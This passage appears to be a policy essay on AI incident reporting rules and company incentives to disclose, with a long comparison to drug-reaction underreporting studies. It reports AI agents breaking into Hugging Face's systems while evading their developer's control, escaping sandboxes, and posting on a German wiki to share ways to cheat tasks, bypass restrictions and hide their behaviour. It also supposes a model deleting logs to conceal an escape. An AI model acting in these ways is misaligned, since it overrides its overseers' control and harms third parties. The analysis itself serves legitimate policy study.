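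The hardest element is whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted it. Greater hacking ability makes a model's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI, and an intrusion with no injuries and limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties. The element is arguably met, however, because the models carried out a cyberattack without human oversight while evading their developer's control, and those are two of the three kinds of conduct in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. Before July 2026 a developer could regard that combination as only theoretical. This argument fails if "demonstrates" requires evidence that a similar attack could have done damage on the statute's scale. The law also doesn't specify a baseline for "increased", so a company could compare the risk with what it believed the week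 before, or with the risk from the previous model.

To conclude that the law required a report, a lawyer advising OpenAI would have had to find that all three elements were met. Suppose the lawyer thought each was 70% likely to be met and treated them as independent. The chance that all three were met would be about 34%, so the lawyer would advise that the law probably did not require a report. When a rule requires several uncertain conditions, companies tend not to report, even if each condition is more likely than not to be met.

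California reached the same result. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The office later told the site that the law is not meant to cover every security incident at an AI company. Snow spoke 16 days before the two detailed reports on the agents' behaviour were published, so the state took its position without the best public evidence on deception. That evidence is less relevant to the risk element, where the state's position is strongest.

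A developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an episode signals greater danger, until after a long investigation. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should not make reporting conditional on this information, because the point of a report is to produce it.

The deception test also misses harm that a model causes because it mistakes a real setting for an exercise. In Anthropic's malicious package incident, for example, Claude had treated its surroundings as simulated. A model that makes this mistake has not deceived its developer, even if it attacks a real company. Mission Local reported that SB 53 also did not cover the Anthropic incidents or similar ones at Meta.

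The answer would be the same in New York and Illinois, because all three states define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena found. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien also concluded in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably fell below all three thresholds.

The EU code fits the facts better. OpenAI has signed it, and an intrusion into another company's production systems is a serious cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading. OpenAI could argue that the research exclusion covers the unreleased model, which caused most of the trouble. But GPT-5.6 Sol also played a part and was already on the market, which probably makes the event reportable. What OpenAI told European officials is not public. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

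### Two invented cases

Imagine a woman who has missed several doses of a prescription heart medicine. She asks a general-purpose chatbot how to catch up, and it tells her to take three times the safe amount. Her heart slows dangerously, she spends three days in hospital and she recovers.

In a hypothetical case, a frontier model working on an ordinary coding task inside a laboratory finds a flaw in its sandbox, gets onto the internet and reads public web pages for six hours. It doesn't interfere with anyone else's systems. Staff notice and shut it down.

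The table applies four tests to these cases and to the Hugging Face break-in. The drug and device rules do not cover general-purpose AI, so those rows show what would happen if legislators extended them to it.

| Test | Hugging Face break-in | Chatbot injury | Escape with no victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, according to the state; arguable under the deception category | No | No, unless the model also deceived its developer |
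| EU code of practice | Probably | Yes, if the developer reasonably suspects the chatbot's role | Doubtful; yes if the model copied out its own weights |
| Drug rule: serious and unexpected | No, because nobody was hurt | Serious, but perhaps not unexpected | No |
| Device rule: serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if repeated | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful |

The chatbot injury would not count in California even if the woman had died. No one stole the model's weights, the model did not deceive anyone at the company, and a wrong answer is not a loss of control in any normal sense. But if the maker of the heart medicine heard about the overdose, it would have to report it to the FDA, because an overdose counts as an adverse drug experience. A slow heartbeat already listed on the label would go in a periodic report.

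The drug rule's idea of "unexpected" does not transfer easily to chatbots. If a developer's published warnings counted as the label, a single warning that the model can give wrong medical advice might make nearly every injury from such advice expected. The warnings would need to be about as specific as a drug label, which lists particular reactions, for the test to be useful. The crash order's thirty-second window works for driving because a mistake at the wheel usually has its effect at once, but a patient may act on a chatbot's bad advice days later.

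The outcome in the laboratory case depends on small details. Suppose the model had also deleted a few log entries to hide its route out. The deception element would then be easier to meet, and the evaluation exclusion would not apply because the model was doing ordinary work. The developer would still have to decide whether the escape showed materially increased catastrophic risk. The rules could therefore treat two equally dangerous escapes differently because only one of the models deleted log entries.

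### Early warning against volume and cost

The main argument for a broad threshold is that a narrow one brings reports too late. Arnold and Llerena point out that if companies have to report only mass casualties and enormous losses, the government learns little it would not have known anyway. In OpenAI's case, staff saw the agents' first escape onto the internet around 26 May. If California had required reports of containment failures within its usual 15 days, one would have been due around 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the Office of Emergency Services had done nothing with the short, confidential form, preparing it would have made someone at OpenAI ask what the agents were doing. The responders who handled the July alerts never got a clear answer to that question.

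The usual objection to mandatory reporting is that it would produce too many reports, but that depends on which events must be reported. Anthropic's large log scan flagged millions of transcripts, and no agency could use a report on each of them. But the company's searches found only four break-ins at real organisations, so a duty to report that kind of event would have produced four filings from Anthropic in about seven months. Reports of injuries linked to chatbots could be far more numerous, because any user can be injured and many reports would prove mistaken or impossible to check. For injuries, a system like the FDA's is more practical, with urgent reports for severe and surprising cases and periodic summaries for the rest.

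Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for many laboratory events. They would keep fast deadlines for a small group of severe incidents and let a company send a simple notice while it is still containing the damage, with details to follow. They argue that a light reporting duty can cover a wide range of events because each report takes little work. But a broad threshold would also push companies to find and investigate more events, which takes much more work than filling in the form.

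Critics of broad thresholds also worry that terms such as "loss of control" can mean almost anything, which creates legal uncertainty. But narrow definitions can be unclear too. California's deception category is narrow, yet it still leaves lawyers arguing over each element. NHTSA's test covers more events and causes fewer arguments, because whether an airbag fired is a matter of record. An AI law could use similar facts. Covino and colleagues suggest asking companies how often an internal model has escaped a sandbox, entered a system without permission, obtained credentials nobody issued to it, disabled monitoring or changed its own permissions. Each is easier to establish than deceptive intent and can be counted even if nobody was harmed.

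But a wider threshold may discourage companies from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by voluntarily searching its records. Under a broad rule, that search would have created several legal duties, while a developer that never searched would have had none. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that if reporting duties arise only from risk assessments, companies can skip the assessments or do them badly. They recommend minimum requirements for companies, and would also let them pool and anonymise their reports.

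Near misses make this problem worse, because often nobody outside the company knows that one happened. In US aviation, pilots and air traffic controllers can report them to a voluntary scheme run by NASA, which promises confidentiality and gives some protection from penalties. The device rule shows that a law can also compel reports of near misses, but it works best where engineers can say what would happen if the fault recurred. They can rarely predict that as firmly from a sandbox escape alone. If the law required AI companies to report only listed facts, and a protected voluntary channel took everything else, companies would not have to guess how bad each near miss might have been.

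### The case for California's narrow text

The strongest defence of the narrow text is political. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had a broader definition, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an incident counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm through, among other things, a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, or a critical failure of technical controls. Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He is probably right, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the event "demonstrably" raised the risk of a critical harm.

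Wiener also defended the weaker law. He told KQED in July that he had worked with the governor on a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". Unlike a broad bill that fails, a narrow law in force creates an office, a form and a legal duty, all of which later amendments can extend.

Lawmakers also had a principled reason to concentrate on extreme events. The expert group that advised Newsom after the veto recommended that they look at marginal risk, the danger beyond what people already accept from older technology such as search engines. The Assembly committee cited that advice to explain the focus on weapons, autonomous crime and evasion of control. Chatbot injuries fit this approach less well, since people also get bad medical advice from websites. Opponents of even the narrow bill objected to needless paperwork, exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of state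 laws, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

Legislators knew the reporting threshold was high. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met it when the law passed. The threshold was easier to defend in 2025, when an autonomous attack on an outside company was still hypothetical, than it is now that several have happened.

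Widening SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires a new act of the legislature, although Newsom's office answered criticism by telling Mission Local that the state had designed the law to change with new threats. The law requires yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology on only three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to rewrite the incident definition. Arnold and Llerena would give an agency limited power to adjust the reporting threshold by regulation, adding new kinds of event and dropping those that experts had come to understand.

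### Proposals to widen it

In August 2026, OpenAI asked for an additional reporting trigger that closely fits its own case. According to The Next Web, the company wants the law to cover "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information, including while a model is still in training or evaluation. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify, as would the Anthropic incident in which Claude reached a company's database. The theft of model weights, an injury to a user, or an escape with no outside target would probably still not be covered.

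The proposal would also require developers to monitor models for such conduct during development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that OpenAI's improvements required substantial engineering and delayed its research. Monitoring is the more valuable half of the request because a wider definition doesn't help with events a company never notices.

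Continuous monitoring is also the more expensive requirement. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and internal reviews could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though he accepted that the safeguards might be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs. Cost is a stronger objection to continuous monitoring than to reporting a break-in that a company already knows about, so legislators could exempt smaller developers from monitoring and still require them to report known break-ins.

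Arnold and Llerena would go further than OpenAI by making loss of control and model theft reportable even when no harm follows. They would also add unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures. The drug rule has a similar emphasis on unexpected events, but it compares them with the drug's label, while Arnold and Llerena would compare them with what the government already knows.

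The state report of November 2026 recommends expanding incident reporting, but the Governor of California's announcement does not propose a new definition. The announcement places expanded reporting in a larger package that includes independent testing at every stage of development and state power to order an emergency shutdown. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Expanded reporting could pass more easily as part of that package, or stall because of the more contentious measures in it. If California widens its definition, New York and Illinois will keep the old one until their own legislatures act, so a developer could have to report an event to California but not to the other two states.

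## Why a company that knows may stay silent

After a developer has found an incident and its lawyers have read the rules, it has to decide whether to tell anyone. Sometimes the law requires a report and the company considers not filing one. More often in 2026, no US law clearly required a report, as with the Hugging Face break-in, and the company was free to choose. When a company has bad news, its incentives often favour silence. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reporting system for AI has to align the incentives of the people involved.

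### Weighing a report against the risk of discovery

A company that considers only its own costs will report an incident if:

R < p × H

R is the expected cost of reporting, including staff time, lawyers, and any investigations and lawsuits that the report sets off. p is the chance that outsiders discover the incident if the company says nothing, and H is what the company loses if they do, including the lawsuits that the incident would have caused anyway, any fine for not reporting, and the trust lost by hiding it.

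California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Suppose that investigations and lawsuits over a serious incident would cost a developer $10 million, and that reporting the incident is certain to trigger them. Reporting then costs $10 million (R), while staying silent and getting caught costs up to $11 million (H), because the developer also pays the fine. The developer therefore reports only if the chance of discovery is above 10/11, or about 91%.

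| Example | Cost of reporting | Cost if caught, before any fine | Chance of discovery needed, no fine | Chance needed, $1m fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor incident, no lawsuits expected | $0.1m | None | Never reports | 10% |
| Serious incident, report certain to bring lawsuits | $10m | $10m | Never reports | 91% |
| Serious incident, 30% chance that a report brings lawsuits | $3m | $10m | 30% | 27% |

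The fine has the most effect on incidents that nobody would sue over. For serious incidents, it has little effect, and confidentiality matters much more. If reporting is certain to lead to lawsuits, the developer will report only when the chance of discovery exceeds 91%, but that threshold falls to 27% if a confidential report has a 30% chance of leading to lawsuits. SB 53 keeps reports out of public view but lets the Office of Emergency Services share them with other state agencies, so a report could still reach a prosecutor.

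If the chance of discovery is only 20% and a report is certain to bring lawsuits, reporting saves the company money only if H, its total loss when a concealed incident is discovered, exceeds $50 million. Lawsuits account for $10 million of that and the fine for $1 million, so lost trust or other penalties would have to account for the remaining $39 million.

California's SB 53 could be more forceful than its maximum fine of $1 million suggests, because the fine applies per violation. A developer that hid 80 reportable incidents could owe up to $80 million. Penalties under other laws may also be larger. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over ChatGPT's risks to the public and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). At that rate, 101 violations would cost more than a single maximum fine in California. However, SB 53's fine doesn't apply to smaller developers or to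 events below the reporting threshold.

The inequality also leaves out people who obey the law because it is the law. Many executives would report an incident that the law clearly covers without making this calculation, so the inequality is a better guide to doubtful cases and to events that no law covers.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

Whether a developer benefits from silence depends partly on how outsiders interpret it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why outsiders should treat silence as bad news. Suppose every developer knows how severe its worst incident was, on a scale from 0 to 100 with all values equally likely, and can prove its score at no cost. If outsiders assume that a silent developer scores the average, 50, every developer below 50 gains by disclosing. The silent developers must then score between 50 and 100, so outsiders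 assume 75, and developers between 50 and 75 now gain by disclosing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the developer with the most severe incident has no reason to disclose. If it worked for AI incidents, governments would have little need to make reporting mandatory.

Ronald Dye (1985) and then Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon (1988) showed that unravelling stops early if outsiders can't tell whether a firm knows anything. A firm with bad news can then pass for one that has no news. Let q be the chance that a developer is ignorant of its own incidents, perhaps because it never searched its logs, and suppose it can't prove its ignorance. Developers that do know their scores will disclose the mild ones and hide the rest. The cut-off settles at the score that outsiders assume for a silent developer. With evenly spread scores, this gives:

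share of informed developers that stay silent = √q / (1 + √q)

chance that a silent developer is hiding something = 1 − √q

| Chance that a developer is ignorant (q) | Informed developers that stay silent | Chance that a silent developer is hiding something |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Not applicable |
| 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 10% | 24% | 68% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% |

If there is even a 1% chance that a developer knows nothing, the worst 9% of informed developers can keep quiet. If that chance is 25%, a silent developer is as likely to be hiding something as to know nothing. The exact numbers depend on the even spread of scores, which I chose to keep the algebra simple, but Jung and Kwon show more generally that firms disclose more as outsiders become surer that the firms are informed.

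AI developers fit these conditions closely, because outsiders rarely know which companies have searched their records, and even a thorough search can't prove there was nothing to find.

### The incentive not to look

A company may prefer not to look for problems if ignorance protects it, especially since looking costs money and can create documents for a prosecutor to subpoena. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell studied this problem in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). For any given amount of knowledge, consumers are better off if firms must share it. But firms may test their products more if they can keep bad results to themselves, so a mandate can reduce how much they discover even as it makes them disclose more of what they find. Mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm its product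 causes however careful it was.

Mandatory reporting for AI developers would work better alongside a duty to monitor, so that companies couldn't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Not looking also hurts the company, because it can't fix a fault it hasn't found, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Shavell proposed instead charging people who report themselves slightly less than they would expect to pay by staying silent. Suppose a violation carries a $50 million penalty and the regulator catches one violator in five. Staying silent costs a company $10 million on average, so it will report itself if the penalty for doing so is $9.9 million. Breaking the rule still costs about $10 million, which preserves nearly all the deterrence, and the regulator doesn't have to investigate companies that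 confess. If the regulator caught only one violator in 50, the penalty for self-reporters would have to be below $1 million.

SB 53 only partly removes the legal risk of reporting. It fines developers for failing to report an incident, but not for the incident itself. However, a report could reveal that the developer broke its own published safety framework, which the law also penalises. The larger risk comes from other laws and authorities. A state attorney general can sue over the same event under consumer protection law, and so can other states and federal agencies. A reduced penalty from one of them does little to encourage reporting if the others offer none.

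### Evidence from cyberattacks

Companies have long faced a similar choice about whether to disclose cyberattacks. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (2018), by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne, compared share price movements for attacks that listed companies had disclosed themselves with those for attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later discovered.

Companies' market value fell by about 3.6% in the month an attack was discovered if they had withheld it, compared with about 0.7% if they had disclosed it. For a company worth $10 billion, that is a loss of $360 million compared with $70 million. Amir and colleagues concluded that managers tend to withhold the more severe attacks. They also estimated that managers disclose an attack when investors already think it about 40% likely, which suggests that many disclosures come only after investors have become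 suspicious.

If the whole difference were a penalty for concealment, a company would do better to disclose whenever the chance of discovery was above about 19% (0.7/3.6). But the withheld attacks were probably worse to begin with, so some of the larger fall reflects the damage rather than the silence. The study also can't include attacks that nobody ever discovered, which are the cases where staying silent worked. The share-price effect is an even weaker guide for AI, because a private company has no daily share price and a model's misbehaviour may not harm the developer's own customers.

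### OpenAI's agents on a German wiki

In May 2026 a swarm of AI agents began using DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. Reuters revealed this on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, had found more than 15,000 edits in which agents shared ways to cheat on tasks, bypass OpenAI's restrictions and hide their behaviour. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. When the site's moderator started deleting pages in June, the agents created backups.

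Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept the episode quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to examine such activity more widely, but colleagues, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team discouraged investigation. If the four are right, the resistance is an example of the incentive not to look, but their account is anonymous and disputed.

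There is better evidence that OpenAI knew about the wiki. The researchers found repeated visits by OpenAI employees. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI visited the site. OpenAI did not give a date in its statement.

OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September and said such incidents needed more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). It called the episode misalignment, meaning the models had failed to follow human intentions, and said the industry had no standard for reporting it. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards".

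That explanation is partly convincing. Security teams already have routines for telling victims about a break-in, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* states that the company at first saw the July attack mainly as a security issue. Posting on a wiki that anyone may edit looks less like a break-in, although the agents also tried to tamper with the site. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the tampering a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed. Even the EU code of practice sets no deadline for reporting this kind of event, according to *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026).

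But a company can answer a direct question without an industry standard. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Pat Ryan, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company had refused to answer.

OpenAI did report the wiki incident to the European Commission, which confirmed this on 7 September but wouldn't say when it received the report. If the report came before the Reuters story, European law may have led OpenAI to disclose information it was keeping from Congress and the public. If it came afterwards, press coverage may have prompted it. Without the date, the case is weak evidence for either explanation.

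SB 53's fine did not affect the decision, because no US law required a report. The chance of discovery may also have looked small, since the wiki was largely dormant and its operator had not publicly traced the agents to OpenAI. But the evidence was on open web pages, much of it under OpenAI's name, and outsiders found it in late August once they started searching.

### More than 100 notices

OpenAI disclosed much more over the next four weeks. On 16 September it published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. By 25 September it had notified dozens of third parties, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It first notified those affected by cases where models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted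 an online service or otherwise harmed a site. It also published anonymised summaries, including cases of "agent spam", its term for agents posting on other people's websites.

OpenAI had sent notices to more than 100 organisations by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026), and the review was still under way. Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) put the data under review at roughly 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes.

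OpenAI may have disclosed more because discovery had become more likely. Within days of the first story, researchers had found at least 10 more sites that the agents had used. But searching 50 petabytes takes time, and OpenAI had been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face break-in, so it would probably have sent some of the notices anyway. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters several days after the story broke that OpenAI had not contacted him.

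### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

OpenAI's July admission quickly led to legal trouble. By 4 August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird had told the company to preserve all its records of the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The coalition also demanded transparency and accountability (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

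California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that his office served an investigative subpoena at about the time OpenAI announced the 100 notices. The Federal Trade Commission was widening its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers that same week.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and seeks civil penalties and a court order.

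Part of California's case against OpenAI uses information from the company itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's admission to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" before the July attack, and OpenAI's own technical report had described those signs in detail. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that disclosing incidents gives the other side evidence.

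The same complaint also gives companies a reason to disclose incidents, because it shows how silence can add to their legal trouble. It accuses OpenAI of stonewalling, refusing to describe every incident it knew about, and answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

It is hard to say how much OpenAI's disclosures contributed to this. Hugging Face had announced the attack and told law enforcement five days before OpenAI admitted its role, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Investigators would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually, but its disclosures let them do so sooner and gave them more information. Reporting therefore left OpenAI worse off, though it was not the whole reason for the lawsuit.

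### Why companies disclose anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published much that no law clearly required. OpenAI released its long technical report on the break-in and let outside researchers study the agents. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, OpenAI also volunteered in July that an internal model, known for disproving a famous conjecture in geometry, had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had missed. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this themselves.

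Fear of discovery explains Anthropic's disclosure even less well. The first victims it contacted had noticed nothing, so it could probably have stayed silent about at least some of its incidents for a long time. OpenAI had admitted to a worse attack nine days earlier, which may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose, because it made Anthropic's incidents look milder and would have made later exposure look worse. Even so, a company interested only in avoiding lawsuits had little reason to start searching for incidents.

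Victims give a company one practical reason to disclose an incident, because it can't control what they say. After the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for details and for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The amount he requested, though not a legal penalty, was 100 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives also pressed for details, and that OpenAI promised a technical report as pressure built.

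Disclosure can also give a company influence over the rules. OpenAI published its misalignment framework before any US legislature had written one, and said it was working with dozens of regulators. If lawmakers borrow from that framework, OpenAI will have helped decide which events count as incidents. Duball reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has said it is in the company's "self-interest" for people to feel that it builds AI safely.

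When disclosure is voluntary, the company chooses which incidents to report, so a detailed account of one is poor evidence that it has disclosed the others. Nolan reports that the outside study of the Hugging Face attack covered roughly the week of the breach and left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated and wouldn't have belonged in a report on Hugging Face. That is a fair point about scope, but if officials had known about the wiki for weeks by 4 September, some of them probably knew when the technical report came out on 26 August.

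### What other developers' silence can show

In the worked example above, an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is ignorant. If the developer stays silent, the outsider should put the chance that it is hiding something at 29%. That chance justifies asking questions but is far too low to support an accusation.

Since July 2026, a developer's silence has probably become somewhat more suspicious. Anthropic showed that a large search of old records is possible, and a developer that had run one and found nothing would have good news to announce. But its lawyers might still advise against announcing it, because a search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first one did, and a later discovery could make the statement look false.

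Evidence from the open web doesn't settle the matter either. By 10 September volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites but hadn't linked most of the new sites to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Those agents may all have been OpenAI's, or some may have belonged to developers that have disclosed nothing.

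Counts of disclosed incidents are also a bad way to rank developers. OpenAI's 100 notices came from an enormous search, and a company with no notices may have searched nothing. It would be more useful to ask each developer which records it has searched, over what period and by what method. A developer could answer without admitting to any incident, and investigators could check the answer against its internal records. If regulators required such answers, ignorance would become a less believable excuse. In the example, cutting the chance of ignorance from 50% to 1% raises the chance from 29% to 90% that a silent developer is hiding something.

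## How many known events are filed, and how late

No one has measured what share of the incidents AI developers know about reaches a regulator, because outsiders have no independent list of those incidents. Drug safety researchers have measured this kind of reporting for decades. Most of their studies cover doctors, who report voluntarily in many countries, and measure how many reports are missing. A few cover the makers of drugs and medical devices, which must report by law and can lose money when they do. Manufacturers resemble AI developers more closely, but the large studies of them measure how late reports arrive rather than how many are missing.

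### Measuring missing drug reports

To measure underreporting, researchers need a second, more complete count of the same events. For adverse drug reactions, they usually search thoroughly in one place for a limited time, for example by reading every patient's notes on a hospital ward or asking a group of doctors to record each reaction they suspect. Then they check how many of those reactions reached the official reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had never reached the system.

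The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, a range wide enough to make the true number of events hard to infer from reports. If a regulator holds 60 reports of a reaction and 94% of cases go unreported, there were 1,000 cases. At 82% there were about 330, and at 98% there were 3,000. The highest of these totals is nine times the lowest, and half of the estimates imply totals outside this range.

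The 94% figure also includes reactions that a thorough search finds but the patient's doctor never connected with the drug. It therefore combines failures to notice an event, to judge it reportable and to file a report. To measure failures to file alone, researchers have to start from events that the people responsible for reporting already knew about.

*Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed ("black triangle") drugs* (Martin, Kapoor and colleagues, 1998) estimated how many suspected reactions to ten new drugs doctors in England reported to the regulator. The study used questionnaires that a research unit there sends to doctors who prescribe certain new medicines. The doctors list what happened to each patient, which events they suspected the drug had caused, and which of those they had reported. They listed 3,045 suspected reactions. Official guidance asked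 them to report every suspected reaction to a new drug, however minor, but they said they had reported 275, or 9%.

Failure to notice reactions can't explain that gap, because these doctors had seen the reaction, suspected the drug and found time to fill in a form other than the regulator's. The true reporting rate may be even lower than 9%, since doctors who return questionnaires are probably more diligent than those who don't.

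The doctors chose sensibly what to report. They reported 32% of the serious reactions missing from the drug's label, 11% of the serious reactions already on the label, and 6.5% of the minor reactions on the label. The first group contained only 81 reactions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 42%. Even at 42%, doctors would have failed to report most of the reactions that a regulator would most want to know about.

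### Why 94% is not a constant

Severity raises reporting in some settings but not in others. Hazell and Shakir found that in five studies of general practice, the median underreporting rate was 95% for all drug reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was still 95% for serious reactions. In the 19 studies that each looked for one serious reaction to one drug, it was 85%.

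*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Alvarez-Requejo, Carvajal and Bégaud, 1998) found far greater underreporting in the Spanish region of Castilla y León, where doctors saw about 1,144 reactions for each one they reported. The figure comes from comparing a short survey, in which 146 family doctors were asked to record every reaction they saw, with a year of reports from the whole region, which had 2.5 million people. For severe reactions the ratio was 605 to one, but the survey caught so few of these that the true ratio could be as low as 151 or as high as 2,431.

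Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) found the most extreme gap in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, a study of two eye drops made by their employer, Laboratorios Sophia. They telephoned 246 patients in Peru who were using the company's glaucoma drops and recorded 94 reactions over 60 days. Adjusted for the number of doses, that was more than 16,000 times the rate at which the company received unprompted reports from the countries where it sold the drops. The calculation assumes that customers used every dose sold and that patients in Peru resemble those elsewhere, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

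The gap is less alarming than it looks because all 94 reactions were mild, and 81% were eye irritation, which the label already mentioned. A regulator has little use for a separate report of every case of irritation from eye drops. When researchers count every trivial event, they can find that nearly all go unreported even though the system may have lost almost nothing of value.

Reporting rates can also be much higher than the median. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* (Aung, Walker and colleagues, 2022) reviews Australian studies, including one in which staff at a hospital had submitted reports for 72% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions to drugs. Two other studies found reporting rates of 48% and 44% for anaphylaxis, a sudden and dangerous allergic reaction. The 44% figure covers reports to the hospitals' own systems, so the share that reached the national regulator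 may have been lower.

A single underreporting rate therefore means little unless we know which events it covers and who was looking for them. Countries also don't keep these rates up to date. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, which covers 2012 to 2021, lists the unknown extent of underreporting as a major limitation and says there are no current estimates for German doctors or patients.

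Police records of ordinary road crashes are also incomplete, especially for minor crashes, which drivers often settle without calling the police. Tesla's own data capture only a minority of the crashes that police record, so they probably cover an even smaller share of all crashes.

### A conspicuous skin disease in Canada

Drugs cause nearly every case of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin comes off in sheets and roughly a third of patients die. Doctors can hardly miss it, so it is a good test of whether they report the events they see. *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions* (Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, 2004) compared Canadian hospital records from 1995 to 2000 with reports to the national reporting programme. The hospital records indicated 674 cases, while the programme had received 25 reports, or 4%.

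Later reviews repeat the 4%, but it is the weaker of the study's two estimates. The hospital records used one code for three related skin conditions and contained 4,349 admissions under it. To estimate how many were for toxic epidermal necrolysis, the deadliest of the three, Mittmann and colleagues used reports from the national programme. Toxic epidermal necrolysis accounted for 25 of the 161 reports on the three conditions (15.5%), and they applied that percentage to the hospital admissions.

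This step assumes that doctors report all three conditions equally often. The 25 then cancels out, and the 4% is the reporting rate for the three conditions together (161 divided by 4,349). If doctors report the deadliest condition more readily than the milder two, which seems likely, then fewer than 674 patients had it and its reporting rate was above 4%.

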